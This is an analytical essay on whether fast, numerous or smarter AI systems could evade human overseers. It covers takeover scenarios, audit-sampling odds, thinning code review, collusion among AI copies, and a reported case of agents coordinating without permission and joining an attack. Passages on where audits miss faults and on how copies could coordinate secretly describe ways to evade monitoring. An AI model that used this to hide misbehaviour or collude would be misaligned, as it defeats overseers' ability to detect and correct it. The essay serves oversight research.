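### A story that is not about speed alone

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is persuasive even though speed adds so little depth, perhaps because the speed gap in the story is so large. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. People gradually work out that the senders are aliens who run our universe as a simulation and think far more slowly than we do. Humanity studies the aliens, hides how much it has understood, and eventually gains power in their world. This takes half a billion years of human time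 and three alien days. If an alien day is about as long as ours, the ratio is roughly 60 billion to one. At Vinge's ratio, three days would give humanity only about 8,000 years.

Yudkowsky gives the humans in this story other advantages besides speed. Their average IQ is 140 on our scale, potential Einsteins are one in a thousand rather than one in a million, and almost all of Earth's combined brainpower works on the message. The humans guess that alien Einsteins may be no better than human undergraduates, and at the end the narrator says that the aliens "weren't very smart" even before allowing for their slower time. The humans have speed, numbers and some advantage in quality. They also have private information, because the aliens don't know that anyone has understood them.

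A test of pure speed would replace these people with one person of ordinary intelligence and the aliens with keepers as clever as he is. He might still succeed if he had half a billion years and stayed sane. But the story barely supports that conclusion, since it never separates speed from the people's other advantages. It is also fiction, so Yudkowsky could decide that the plan worked. He uses the story to make a different argument, that a powerful mind could learn far more from a little evidence than people expect.

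### What a fast mind still has to wait for

Thinking faster does not make anything else happen faster. Suppose a human schemer would need 100 days to carry out a plan, with 40 spent thinking and 60 spent waiting for deliveries, replies and other people's decisions. A mind that thinks a million times faster would still need 60 days.

Drexler considered this objection for engineering and thought that experiments would slow AI engineers less than one might expect, because they would replace many experiments with calculation and run others on tiny devices that could be built in minutes and moved a million times a second. His reply depends on technology that nobody has built, though it is reasonable in principle for materials whose behaviour a machine can calculate. It is less convincing for overseers, because a system cannot make a human reader answer faster or build a thousand exact copies of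 him to practise on.

If a keeper takes one minute to read and answer each message, an eight-hour day allows 480 exchanges. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster has almost two years to think between messages, but he gets no more answers than a slow prisoner would. He can plan every sentence carefully and prepare for every reply he can imagine. But he can't find out any sooner which of his guesses about the keeper are wrong, and each wrong guess may make the keeper suspicious.

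Overseers can also slow things down, but they do better to slow the prisoner than their own replies. A keeper who takes a day to check each message properly gives a prisoner who never stops thinking another 2,700 years to prepare the next one. Chalmers points out that nothing would stop people from reducing the clock speed of a simulated world while they worked on something else. The keepers' disadvantage in speed would then be partly their own choice. A chatbot that runs only when someone sends it a message already does no thinking while its user considers the reply.

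Delay makes a fast AI less useful, since people usually want it for its speed. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to keep a superhuman mind safe would also make it clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. He was writing about rules built into the mind, but the same pressure would act on a company whose system waited a day for approval while a competitor's did not. This is a good reason to expect overseers to give up time they could have kept, but it does not show that a fast mind would beat overseers who did keep it.

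A fast system can also run out of evidence to reason from. Yudkowsky notes that one bit of evidence cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. If an overseer has chosen one of 1,024 equally likely inspection schedules, a system needs on average at least ten bits of evidence about the schedule to identify it, however long it thinks.

Yudkowsky replies that this limit is far above anything people achieve, so a better thinker could extract much more from the evidence it already has. He is right that the limit leaves a lot of room, but the people in his story spend years on the first image from the stars and still have two rival theories of it. The second image arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits, which take about two minutes to receive, are enough to decide between the theories. Until then, they had enough time but too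 little data, and an overseer who keeps his schedule secret can put a fast system in the same position.

### Fast talk

Current AI systems already write much faster than people, and researchers have measured how much that speed helps in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

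The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers and three more skilled groups: 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation, and the most persuasive of them could win £1,000. Compared with the control group, the ordinary workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's best by 7.2, the debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised their donations by an average of 21 pence, and canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

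The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and by restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' effect rose by one point, which could easily have been chance. The AI had been writing 294 words per message with a delay of under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

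The evidence leans toward the AI's advantage being fast production of facts rather than better argument. At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the restriction. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

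But the experiment does not cleanly separate the two explanations. The restriction both shortened and delayed the messages, so the effects of length and pace can't be told apart. Short messages also leave less room for a good argument. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker, which could mean that the arguments were worse or only that there were fewer of them. The experiment also did not randomize the number of claims.

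The claim-counting explanation also fits the coached debaters rather badly. Coaching raised their number of claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. Either each of the debaters' claims was more effective, or something besides the number of claims helped them.

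The experiment also probably did not test speed of thought, because the restriction made the AI's messages shorter and later without slowing its thinking. Vinge's prisoner would use his extra years to prepare a few perfect sentences. The restricted AI, with its short messages and long pauses, was closer to his position, and it did no better than a well-prepared human. However, current systems are far less extreme than his prisoner, and the ones tested had instructions to provide information rather than to spend a long time planning each reply.

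Persuading strangers differs from deceiving a monitor. A persuader can change someone's mind about a policy using only true statements, which isn't deception. The participants weren't trying to detect lies, and they had no record of their partner's conduct to compare with what it told them. A monitor usually has to decide whether a particular thing happened, and may be able to stop reading and look it up.

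Even so, the participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. That should worry an overseer who has to rely on conversation. If a fast system mixed false claims with true ones, the false ones might go equally unnoticed by an overseer who had no time to check them.

Most of the persuasion also wore off over time. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An overseer persuaded by a faster AI might likewise come to doubt his decision, but this would help only if he could still reverse it.

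## Number: many copies and more output than anyone can check

Each AI persuader in those experiments dealt with one person at a time, but a company can run as many copies of a system as its computers allow. The system's overseers might then face a huge number of minds, none of which thinks faster or more deeply than they do.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that many AI systems working together could be dangerous without superintelligence. In the usual story, an AI far more intelligent than people hacks, persuades and invents its way to power. Karnofsky instead imagines AI systems with roughly human abilities that, for whatever reason, join forces to overthrow humanity. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the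 internet. He thinks we should worry about such people, and he does not assume they are cleverer than us.

Karnofsky uses "superintelligence" to mean abilities vastly beyond those of humans. The crowd of AI copies he describes might still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's collective sense if its members were well enough organised. So his claim is that the danger does not depend on the quality of the AIs' intelligence, and he also leaves speed aside.

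### How many copies

Karnofsky's estimate of the numbers starts from the fact that training an AI model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposed that the first AI able to do more or less any intellectual work that a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. Training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computation that went into training could therefore run a single copy for

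10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 317 million years. Equivalently, it could run some 300 million copies for one year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

The number of copies is the computation used for training divided by the computation needed to run each copy. Both figures are guesses, and an error in either changes the result by the same factor. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes one tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central estimate for running, with the same training figure, reduces the number of copies to about 30 million, though he notes that using her central estimates for both would give a larger number than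 his own. A developer that had rented its computers would also have to pay again to run the copies, but one that had just demonstrated such a system could presumably raise the money. Even if Karnofsky's number were ten times too high, there would still be as many copies as a large country has workers.

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a detailed response to Karnofsky's post, puts the cost of the estimated 10^30 operations at about $10 trillion in 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output. It suggests that the price of computation halves every two and a half to four years, which would reduce the cost to between $160 billion and $740 billion by 2036. Its author expects a government to direct and fund the work.

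The response also gives reasons to doubt that anyone could put so many workers to use. If the manager of a commodity trading firm suddenly had a million new staff, she would have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy before most of them could do anything. Directing a thousand office workers may be harder than directing a thousand robots in a mine, because the office workers must do things in the right order without getting in one another's way. Many discoveries are also worth little until somebody has built a product, tested it and won approval for it, which can take ten to fifteen years for a new drug. But the first developer might have only six months to two years before its rivals caught up.

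In response to these doubts, the author suggests that scientific research may divide easily into parts, that organisations would have time to prepare as weaker systems arrived, and that more capable AIs could manage the others. But if AIs manage other AIs, human overseers mostly see what the managers report, and they have to worry about the managers' honesty too. The author still finds an AI takeover plausible and does not think having hundreds of millions of AIs is critical to that conclusion. This seems right, since far fewer AIs in important jobs could also do great harm.

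### Power and secrecy

Karnofsky's argument is mainly about power. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. An army that vastly outnumbers its opponents can win even if they see it coming, so Karnofsky does not have to show that AIs could deceive us to argue that they could defeat us.

Karnofsky's scenario still requires some concealment, because the AIs begin on computers that people can switch off. If everyone realised early on what the AIs were trying to do, people could shut down or attack the places where most of the servers are. The AIs would first have to acquire property that is safe from a shutdown, and Karnofsky thinks they could do so by recruiting human allies or exploiting weak computer security. More copies could look for more weaknesses and approach more potential allies. But anyone they approach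 might report them, so approaching more people raises the chance of being exposed as well as the chance of finding an ally.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people run very few human-level AIs, and thinks it might be more dangerous in some ways. A single AI that got loose would find plenty of computing power for sale and little competition for it, and it could build up its resources while looking like an ordinary business. It would have no advantage in number when it most needed to avoid attention, and would gain one only later, once it had enough computing power to run many copies of itself.

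He expects some warning signs before any takeover but doubts that they would be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, he says, people start fighting quite suddenly when they see a chance to succeed together. The people who saw the warning signs could do the same. Whether they would act in time depends on how clear the signs were, which we can't infer from the size of the crowd.

### A crowd compared with one fast mind

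A thousand copies at human speed and one mind at a thousand times human speed do about the same amount of thinking in a day. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace argues that the fast mind has the advantage, because the copies have to divide the task and spend effort communicating.

Many copies can divide up the search for a gap in an overseer's checks, because each copy can look in a different place. Keeping a story straight is harder for them than for a single mind. If an overseer questions a thousand copies separately about the same incident, they must all have agreed on what happened, whereas a single mind only has to remember what it said. Communication is also harder for conspirators than for Grace's honest workers, because their messages take time and an overseer may read them.

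Copies may also gain less from diversity than human teams do, because they start with the same knowledge and blind spots. They can diverge later as they do different jobs. A company could get more variety by running several different models, but those models might have different goals, which would make a conspiracy harder.

A crowd has a clearer advantage over the people who must read its work. One participant in Grace's reading group pointed out that attention in a scientific field is limited, grows only in proportion to the number of researchers, and goes mostly to a few papers. The number of researchers whose work gets much attention therefore grows far more slowly than the field. New researchers at least read other people's work as well as adding their own, whereas a company that adds a million AI workers may not add any human readers.

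The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed measuring a system by how many experts, working for how long, it can beat. This is useful for thinking about oversight because overseers are also limited in number and time. If a system can beat ten experts who have a week, one auditor with an afternoon should not expect to match it, though a hundred experts with a year might. The measure does not identify where the ability comes from, since a fast mind, a crowd and a deep thinker could all get the same score. But if the system starts to lose when its opponents get more people or more time, overseers could in principle make up for its advantage by adding people or taking longer. If it keeps winning no matter how many experts it faces or how long they work, its advantage is probably one of quality. Even then, checking work is often easier than doing it, so a system that beats a group of experts at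 a task might not be able to fool them about the result.

### Two hundred audits a day

Suppose that a crowd of AI workers produces 20,000 pieces of work a day. Their overseers have time to audit 200 of these, which they choose at random, and they recognise the fault in half of the faulty work they audit. The chance that they catch any particular bad act is

(200 / 20,000) × 1/2 = 0.5%.

A system that misbehaves once therefore has a 99.5% chance of getting away with it, but the volume of work protects it much less if it misbehaves repeatedly. If the chances of detection are independent, the overseers have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995^100) of catching at least one of a hundred acts. That probability passes 50% by the 139th act and reaches 95% by about the 600th.

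Greater volume alone would not hide a campaign. The next table keeps the number of audits at 200 and increases the daily output tenfold.

| Pieces of work | Bad acts among them | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 39% |
| 200,000 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 39% |

Extra output helps a system hide its misbehavior only if the misbehavior doesn't grow as fast as the output. If one piece of work in every 200 is bad, 200 audits are about as likely to find a bad one among 200,000 pieces as among 20,000. Adding copies that all misbehave at the same rate therefore doesn't make them harder to catch, but adding honest copies does make a single dishonest one harder to find.

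More auditing would help, but even if the overseers audited all 20,000 pieces, they would miss a single bad act half the time, because they recognise only half of the faults they read. An AI monitor that read everything would miss just as many unless it was better at recognising faults. Overseers can hire more readers to cover the volume of output, but the remaining misses depend on how hard the faults are to see.

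Overseers also don't have to choose at random. If they can dismiss nine tenths of the work as too trivial to do any harm, they can spend all 200 audits on the other 2,000 pieces. They then catch a single bad act 5% of the time, and at least one of a hundred bad acts more than 99% of the time. But a system that can identify the work they dismiss may put its bad act there.

Overseers who catch one copy misbehaving also have reason to suspect all the others and can withdraw the whole model, whereas an employer who catches one clerk stealing learns little about the other clerks. Overseers can also put a single copy through a thousand staged temptations and apply the results to the rest, provided that it does not realise they are staged. These advantages help little if a single act can do irreversible damage, because the overseers in the example would have only a 1 in 200 chance of catching that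 act in advance.

### What happened to review at one company

Software companies already produce more code than their staff can easily check. A programmer submits a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

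By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. AI may not have caused all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. People left written comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If these percentages start from the same months as the volume figures, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before,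 while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. They take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A stable merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient, and the reversal rate excludes faults that nobody has noticed yet.

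This makes the study weak evidence about deliberate deception. Developers usually reverse a change because something has visibly gone wrong, and a saboteur would try to avoid visible problems. The study also does not show that the shift to AI review made things worse, since the AI reviewers may have caught more faults than the people they replaced. To find out, researchers would have to plant faults and count how many each kind of reviewer caught, which would also replace the assumed 50% in the audit example with a measured rate.

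When the company in the study had more work than its reviewers could read, it let much of that work bypass them rather than slow the writing until they caught up. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so others may behave differently, but there are signs of thinner review elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for the others, so both were getting less attention.

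In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Reviewers there had too much work of every kind, but they do not seem to have checked AI work less because it came from an AI.

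### Copies that have to keep a secret

To mislead an overseer together, many copies must coordinate without the overseer noticing. Karnofsky mostly assumes they could. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* gives two reasons to think so. Near-identical systems should be good at predicting one another, and developers may train them to work in teams. But it also points out that people evolved together for hundreds of thousands of years, yet they are still bad at judging what others are thinking and struggle to make promises that others can rely on. Copies that kept learning in different jobs might also become less alike.

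Exact copies of an AI might need few messages to coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in a strange town may both go to the railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. Copies that reason alike could settle on a common plan in the same way, but only if they had the same evidence. An overseer could disrupt the plan by giving each copy different information, or by making some of them believe it is time to act.

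Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that overseers can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. He adapted the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI. His answer is that collusion among diverse systems is fragile. Suppose overseers separately ask twenty different systems whether a design has a dangerous flaw. If nineteen hide the flaw and one reports it, the overseers can check the report, and the deception fails. Each conspirator therefore has to rely on all the others, including some it may never have communicated with. Adding more systems to this arrangement helps the overseers, because each one is another possible informer.

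Yudkowsky replied that it is hubris to think you can make twenty entities much smarter than you betray one another when they would all do better by cooperating. They could predict each other's reasoning well enough to know that cooperation would be returned, but people could not predict it well enough to join the bargain. He also worried that AIs assigned to expose deception would have to become good at thinking about it. Drexler responded that dismissing a promising approach would require something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky did not claim to have a proof, and he accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate.

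One way to encourage AI systems to inform on each other is to give two of them exactly opposite goals, so that whatever benefits one harms the other. Yudkowsky allowed that at least one of them might then have a reason to defect, but said that setting such goals would require far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods provide. A reward for informing would be easier to arrange, but it works only if the system wants the reward more than it wants the conspiracy to succeed.

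Yudkowsky's reply depends on quality, since his entities are much smarter than their overseers, and it has less force when applied to twenty systems of human ability. Drexler's systems are diverse, while Karnofsky's 300 million are copies of one model, with similar knowledge and perhaps the same aims. A company that ran only those copies could not rely on Drexler's argument, but it might get some protection by using different models to check them. It would probably need several such models, because each member of a conspiracy of two has to trust only one other.

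There is now some evidence that large numbers of AI agents can coordinate without permission. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They also found that about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

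We cannot tell from the report how much the agents' number helped them avoid detection, because the investigators had no smaller group to compare them with. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the findings, notes that the investigation's scope did not include how well the safeguards worked. He also writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, so the incident is better evidence of unauthorised cooperation than of a conspiracy against overseers. It hardly tests Drexler's claim about diverse systems, since one internal model was responsible for most of the activity and a second for only about 5%. The number of agents did make the investigation harder. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, and they delegated much of the work to AI agents that Wijk and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

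## Quality: plans an overseer could not recognise

Enough readers could have gone through all those transcripts by hand for the investigators, but more readers would not help against a plan whose harm nobody could see even after studying every word. Yudkowsky has two terms for agents that might have such plans. An agent is cognitively uncontainable for an observer who cannot consider all of its options, so it may do something he never thought of. It is strongly uncontainable if he would not expect its best plans to work even after hearing them, unless somebody also told him further facts.

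His example is a fuller version of the air conditioner example in *AGI Ruin*. A person from the tenth century tries to guess how people in the twentieth cool their houses. This person understands the problem and might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but he would not think of an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, he wouldn't expect the machine to cool anything, because he doesn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

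### Rich domains

An agent can be uncontainable in one domain and not in another. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to an observer, if its possibilities are too numerous and irregular for the observer to search for all the best strategies, and if the observer's knowledge of the domain does not easily set firm limits on what could happen. Tic-tac-toe is not rich for an adult, because a game lasts at most nine moves and anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess has too many positions for a person to search, but a person can still be sure that no pawn will move backwards.

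Those limits hold only while the players stick to moves within the game. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, the online encyclopedia Yudkowsky helped found, points out that every game takes place in the real world, where a player might pay a bystander to punch his opponent. Yudkowsky therefore counts almost all real-world problems as rich or possibly rich.

Overseers can limit the options a system has. A system that may only mark loan applications "approve" or "refuse" has fewer ways to surprise them than one that also writes to the applicants, though it is less useful. Overseers can also use what they know for certain to rule out plans. A chemist can reject a scheme for turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents without reading the details, even if its inventor is much cleverer than she is.

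Surprise is weak evidence of superior intelligence. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play chess at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. But Arbital adds that an agent less competent than a person could also be unpredictable, if it searched among options that people find hard to handle.

### Inventing, recognising and understanding

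A person may understand a plan he could not have invented. Few people could have invented the zip fastener, but most understand it after using one. Similarly, an overseer who reads a plan before anyone carries it out may understand what it would do. He is worse off if he has to guard against plans that nobody will show him. A builder who has never imagined a cannon will make the city walls too thin, even if he would have seen the danger at once from a drawing.

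The tenth-century householder has a different problem. He sees the drawing but doesn't recognise that the machine would work. He could learn to understand it, whereas no amount of teaching would help a dog understand what its owner is doing when filling in a tax return.

To deceive an overseer who reads its plan, an AI needs him to miss the plan's harm. Judging whether a plan is harmful is different from judging whether it will achieve its stated purpose. The overseer may well refuse a plan that looks useless, so a deceptive plan has to look as though it will do something good, while he misses what else it will do. In the nineteenth century, many families put up wallpaper coloured with an arsenic pigment. They correctly expected it to brighten the room, but many had no idea that it might poison them. A manufacturer who knew about the danger could have deceived them without being any cleverer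 than they were.

An AI can deceive an overseer with a plan he could understand if someone explained it, because a deceiver has no reason to explain. But whether he could understand the plan affects what he can do about it. If the family only lacks a fact, a chemist can test the wallpaper and explain the result. If no explanation could make them understand, they must either take the chemist's word for it or refuse all new wallpaper. The claim that a system *would* get a harmful plan past its overseers therefore requires only that they fail to recognise it, while the claim that no amount of advice or study could help them also requires that they be unable to understand it.

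*Cognitive uncontainability* defines the strong version as one where the agent knows some facts we don't and can use them to form strategies whose success we could not recognise in advance. A mind of higher quality might gather more of this private information, but a mind of the same quality as ours could also have it if it had been somewhere we had not.

### What separates the tenth century from the twentieth

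The gap in the air conditioner example comes from many people working over a long time, though Yudkowsky offers it as a model of what it would be like to face a better mind. People in the tenth century had much the same brains as we do, and a baby from that time who grew up today could become a refrigeration engineer. We know more than they did because a great many people spent a thousand years finding things out and writing them down.

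Yudkowsky uses this to strengthen his case. He suggests that if some people could get so far ahead of others, we have little reason to think we are the first generation that nobody could surprise in this way. That is a good reason to expect such gaps in future. But the example also shows that minds no better than an observer's own can produce a plan he cannot recognise, which supports the view that speed and number might be enough.

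A rough calculation can estimate how much speed or how many copies it would take. If the world's population averaged 500 million over those thousand years, and one person in ten thousand did work that contributed to modern technology, the total was 50 million years of work. Karnofsky's 300 million copies could do that much work in two months. A single mind running a million times faster than a person would need 50 years. Either would still have to wait for experiments, and the copies would lose time by duplicating one another's work, so both might take much longer.

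An overseer could watch a crowd of AI workers build up their new science gradually, whereas the householder encounters the air conditioner all at once. The workers would run experiments, order equipment and leave notes. If they worked slowly enough, the overseer could learn the subject along with them, and no drawing would look as strange to him as the blueprint does to the householder. If they covered a thousand years of science in two months, he would fall behind because he had only two months to study it, and a slower pace would help him.

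### Whether quality reduces to speed and number

If extra time and minds can always make up for lower quality, overseers could in principle understand any plan. The physicist David Deutsch takes a similar view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he claims that humans can explain anything that can be explained. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* discusses the book.

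In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview, *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that people and artificial general intelligence have the same range of thought. He says our brains can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and technology can raise both limits. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. The astronomer Martin Rees believes that some concepts may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, whatever hardware we add. Deutsch replies that if such concepts required a special part of the brain, that part would only be computing which signals to send to the other parts, so an artificial device could do the same job.

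Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults struggle with tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could, unless they have brain damage, though they might have to acquire much of a culture first. He compares them with an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. He is claiming that people could come to understand such things, which allows for a very large gap in what they understand now. An overseer who would need ten years of study, or a brain implant that does not exist yet, to understand a plan cannot judge it this week.

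The step from running a program to understanding it is also doubtful. Suppose a chess program takes a trillion elementary steps to choose a move, and a clerk works through them by hand at one per second. After about 32,000 years he would have an excellent move but would not know why it was good. A commenter on the forum post similarly argues that a child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing what any of it was for. In the discussion under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one participant adds that if understanding is narrower than computation, there can be things people cannot understand, for example because complex patterns hide them. Deutsch's argument about hardware is not his only one, but it is the clearer half of his case, and it does not by itself show that people can understand everything they can compute.

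Bostrom's claim about indirect reach, that each form could eventually build the others, gives the reduction weaker support. It would make the three forms interchangeable in the long run, but they would still be distinct, because building a system with an ability does not give the builder that ability.

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view to Deutsch. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats cannot, and humans may be able to grasp properties that monkeys cannot. McGinn argued in 1989 that human minds are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. If he is right, more time and more philosophers would not solve that problem, but it does not follow that we are closed to anything an overseer needs to know.

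In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) argues more broadly that human science and mathematics may capture only a small part of reality. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given us few abilities beyond those that helped our ancestors survive. Culture and technology have since greatly extended these abilities, but Wolpert is not sure they have added any wholly new ones. He also points out that nearly all our mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, like human language, and suggests that this common structure may reflect the simplicity of the people who made it.

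One of Wolpert's arguments is that every other species that has ever lived was unable to understand some feature of reality that we know about, so we should expect that there are features we can't understand either. He calls this argument crude, and he is right. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has been true of all *n* cases so far, the probability that it is true of the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a billion species, that is almost 1. But no other species can do algebra either, so the same rule would make it almost certain that we can't. We already know that humans are unusual in the relevant respect, and the rule doesn't account for this.

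Another of Wolpert's arguments imagines a computer that can consult an oracle, a device that instantly answers questions no ordinary computer can settle. A machine with a stronger oracle could answer still more questions, and so on without end. However much we improve our minds, a machine higher in this sequence could do things we cannot. This may well be true, but an AI system would probably be no higher in the sequence than we are. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligent machines must obey the laws of physics, and that known physics gives them no way to compute anything an ordinary computer could not. They might just compute the same things with much less effort. Their remaining advantage would then be speed and memory, as Deutsch says.

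Wolpert therefore gives better reasons to think that reality exceeds our understanding than to think that an AI's understanding would exceed ours in kind. A language model might share some of our limits because it learns from human text and produces strings of symbols.

This dispute matters less to overseers than one might expect. An overseer with a deadline could face a gap in speed, memory and learning too large to close in time, even if Deutsch is right. And even if McGinn is right about some things, overseers fully understand the harms they care most about, such as people dying or losing control of their institutions. At most, they could be unable to understand how a plan would lead to those harms, and they can refuse plans they do not understand.

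### Indirect reach as the missing premise

The argument that undetectable AI is near needs a premise connecting fast and numerous systems to systems of higher quality. Indirect reach might supply it. If fast and numerous systems can build minds of higher quality, then plans we couldn't recognise may be near too. But according to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's view is only that the forms could "ultimately" lead to one another, which leaves the timing open.

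Until the conversion is complete, the system is still only fast or numerous, and overseers can watch it. Suppose building the better mind takes ten month-long training runs on large computers, one after another. Thinking a million times faster would shorten the design work between runs, but not the runs themselves. If the overseers review the use of their computers every month and have a 20% chance of noticing an unauthorised run each time, the chance that the whole project goes unnoticed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If a cleverer design needs only three runs, the chance rises to about 51%. These figures assume that the checks are independent, and a system that knew exactly what the review left out could have a much better chance of going unnoticed.

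Wolpert's doubts, if correct, would make the conversion harder. If human culture has extended our abilities without adding new kinds, a very fast humanlike mind might likewise only extend the abilities it already has. But evolution produced human minds without understanding them, so a fast mind might find a better one by trial and error. That would take many trials, and each would give the overseers another chance to notice.

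The fast system would also face the same problem as its overseers. If a mind of higher quality can deceive any mind of ordinary quality, the fast system could not be sure that the higher-quality system it built shared its aims. This might not stop a system that was reckless or had solved the problem, but people who argue from indirect reach that oversight is hopeless seldom explain why the fast system's oversight of its creation would succeed.

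When developers choose to build the better mind themselves, the argument hardly needs indirect reach, since the prediction is only that people will build a higher-quality system with AI help. Anyone making the argument then has to consider whether overseers will use the intermediate systems as monitors, because each advance in the system being overseen could also improve the monitors.

### Checking what nobody could have found

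Even if a system reaches conclusions that no person would have reached, people may still be able to check them, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A child with a calculator can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97, even if she could not have found the factors.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced results by its model Astra on ten long-standing problems, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) reported that each problem had been open for at least ten years and that OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript along with formal versions of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Authors mark an unproved step in Lean with the word "sorry", and the ten proofs contained none. Astra wrote the formal versions itself, according to a statement by OpenAI quoted in thezvi's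 *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, regardless of who wrote it or why, so the fact that Astra wrote both the proofs and their formal versions doesn't affect the check. A person still has to read the statement of each theorem to make sure it means what mathematicians intended, but can do that without following the proof. Lean could therefore check a proof that no one understands, even one far too long to read in a lifetime.

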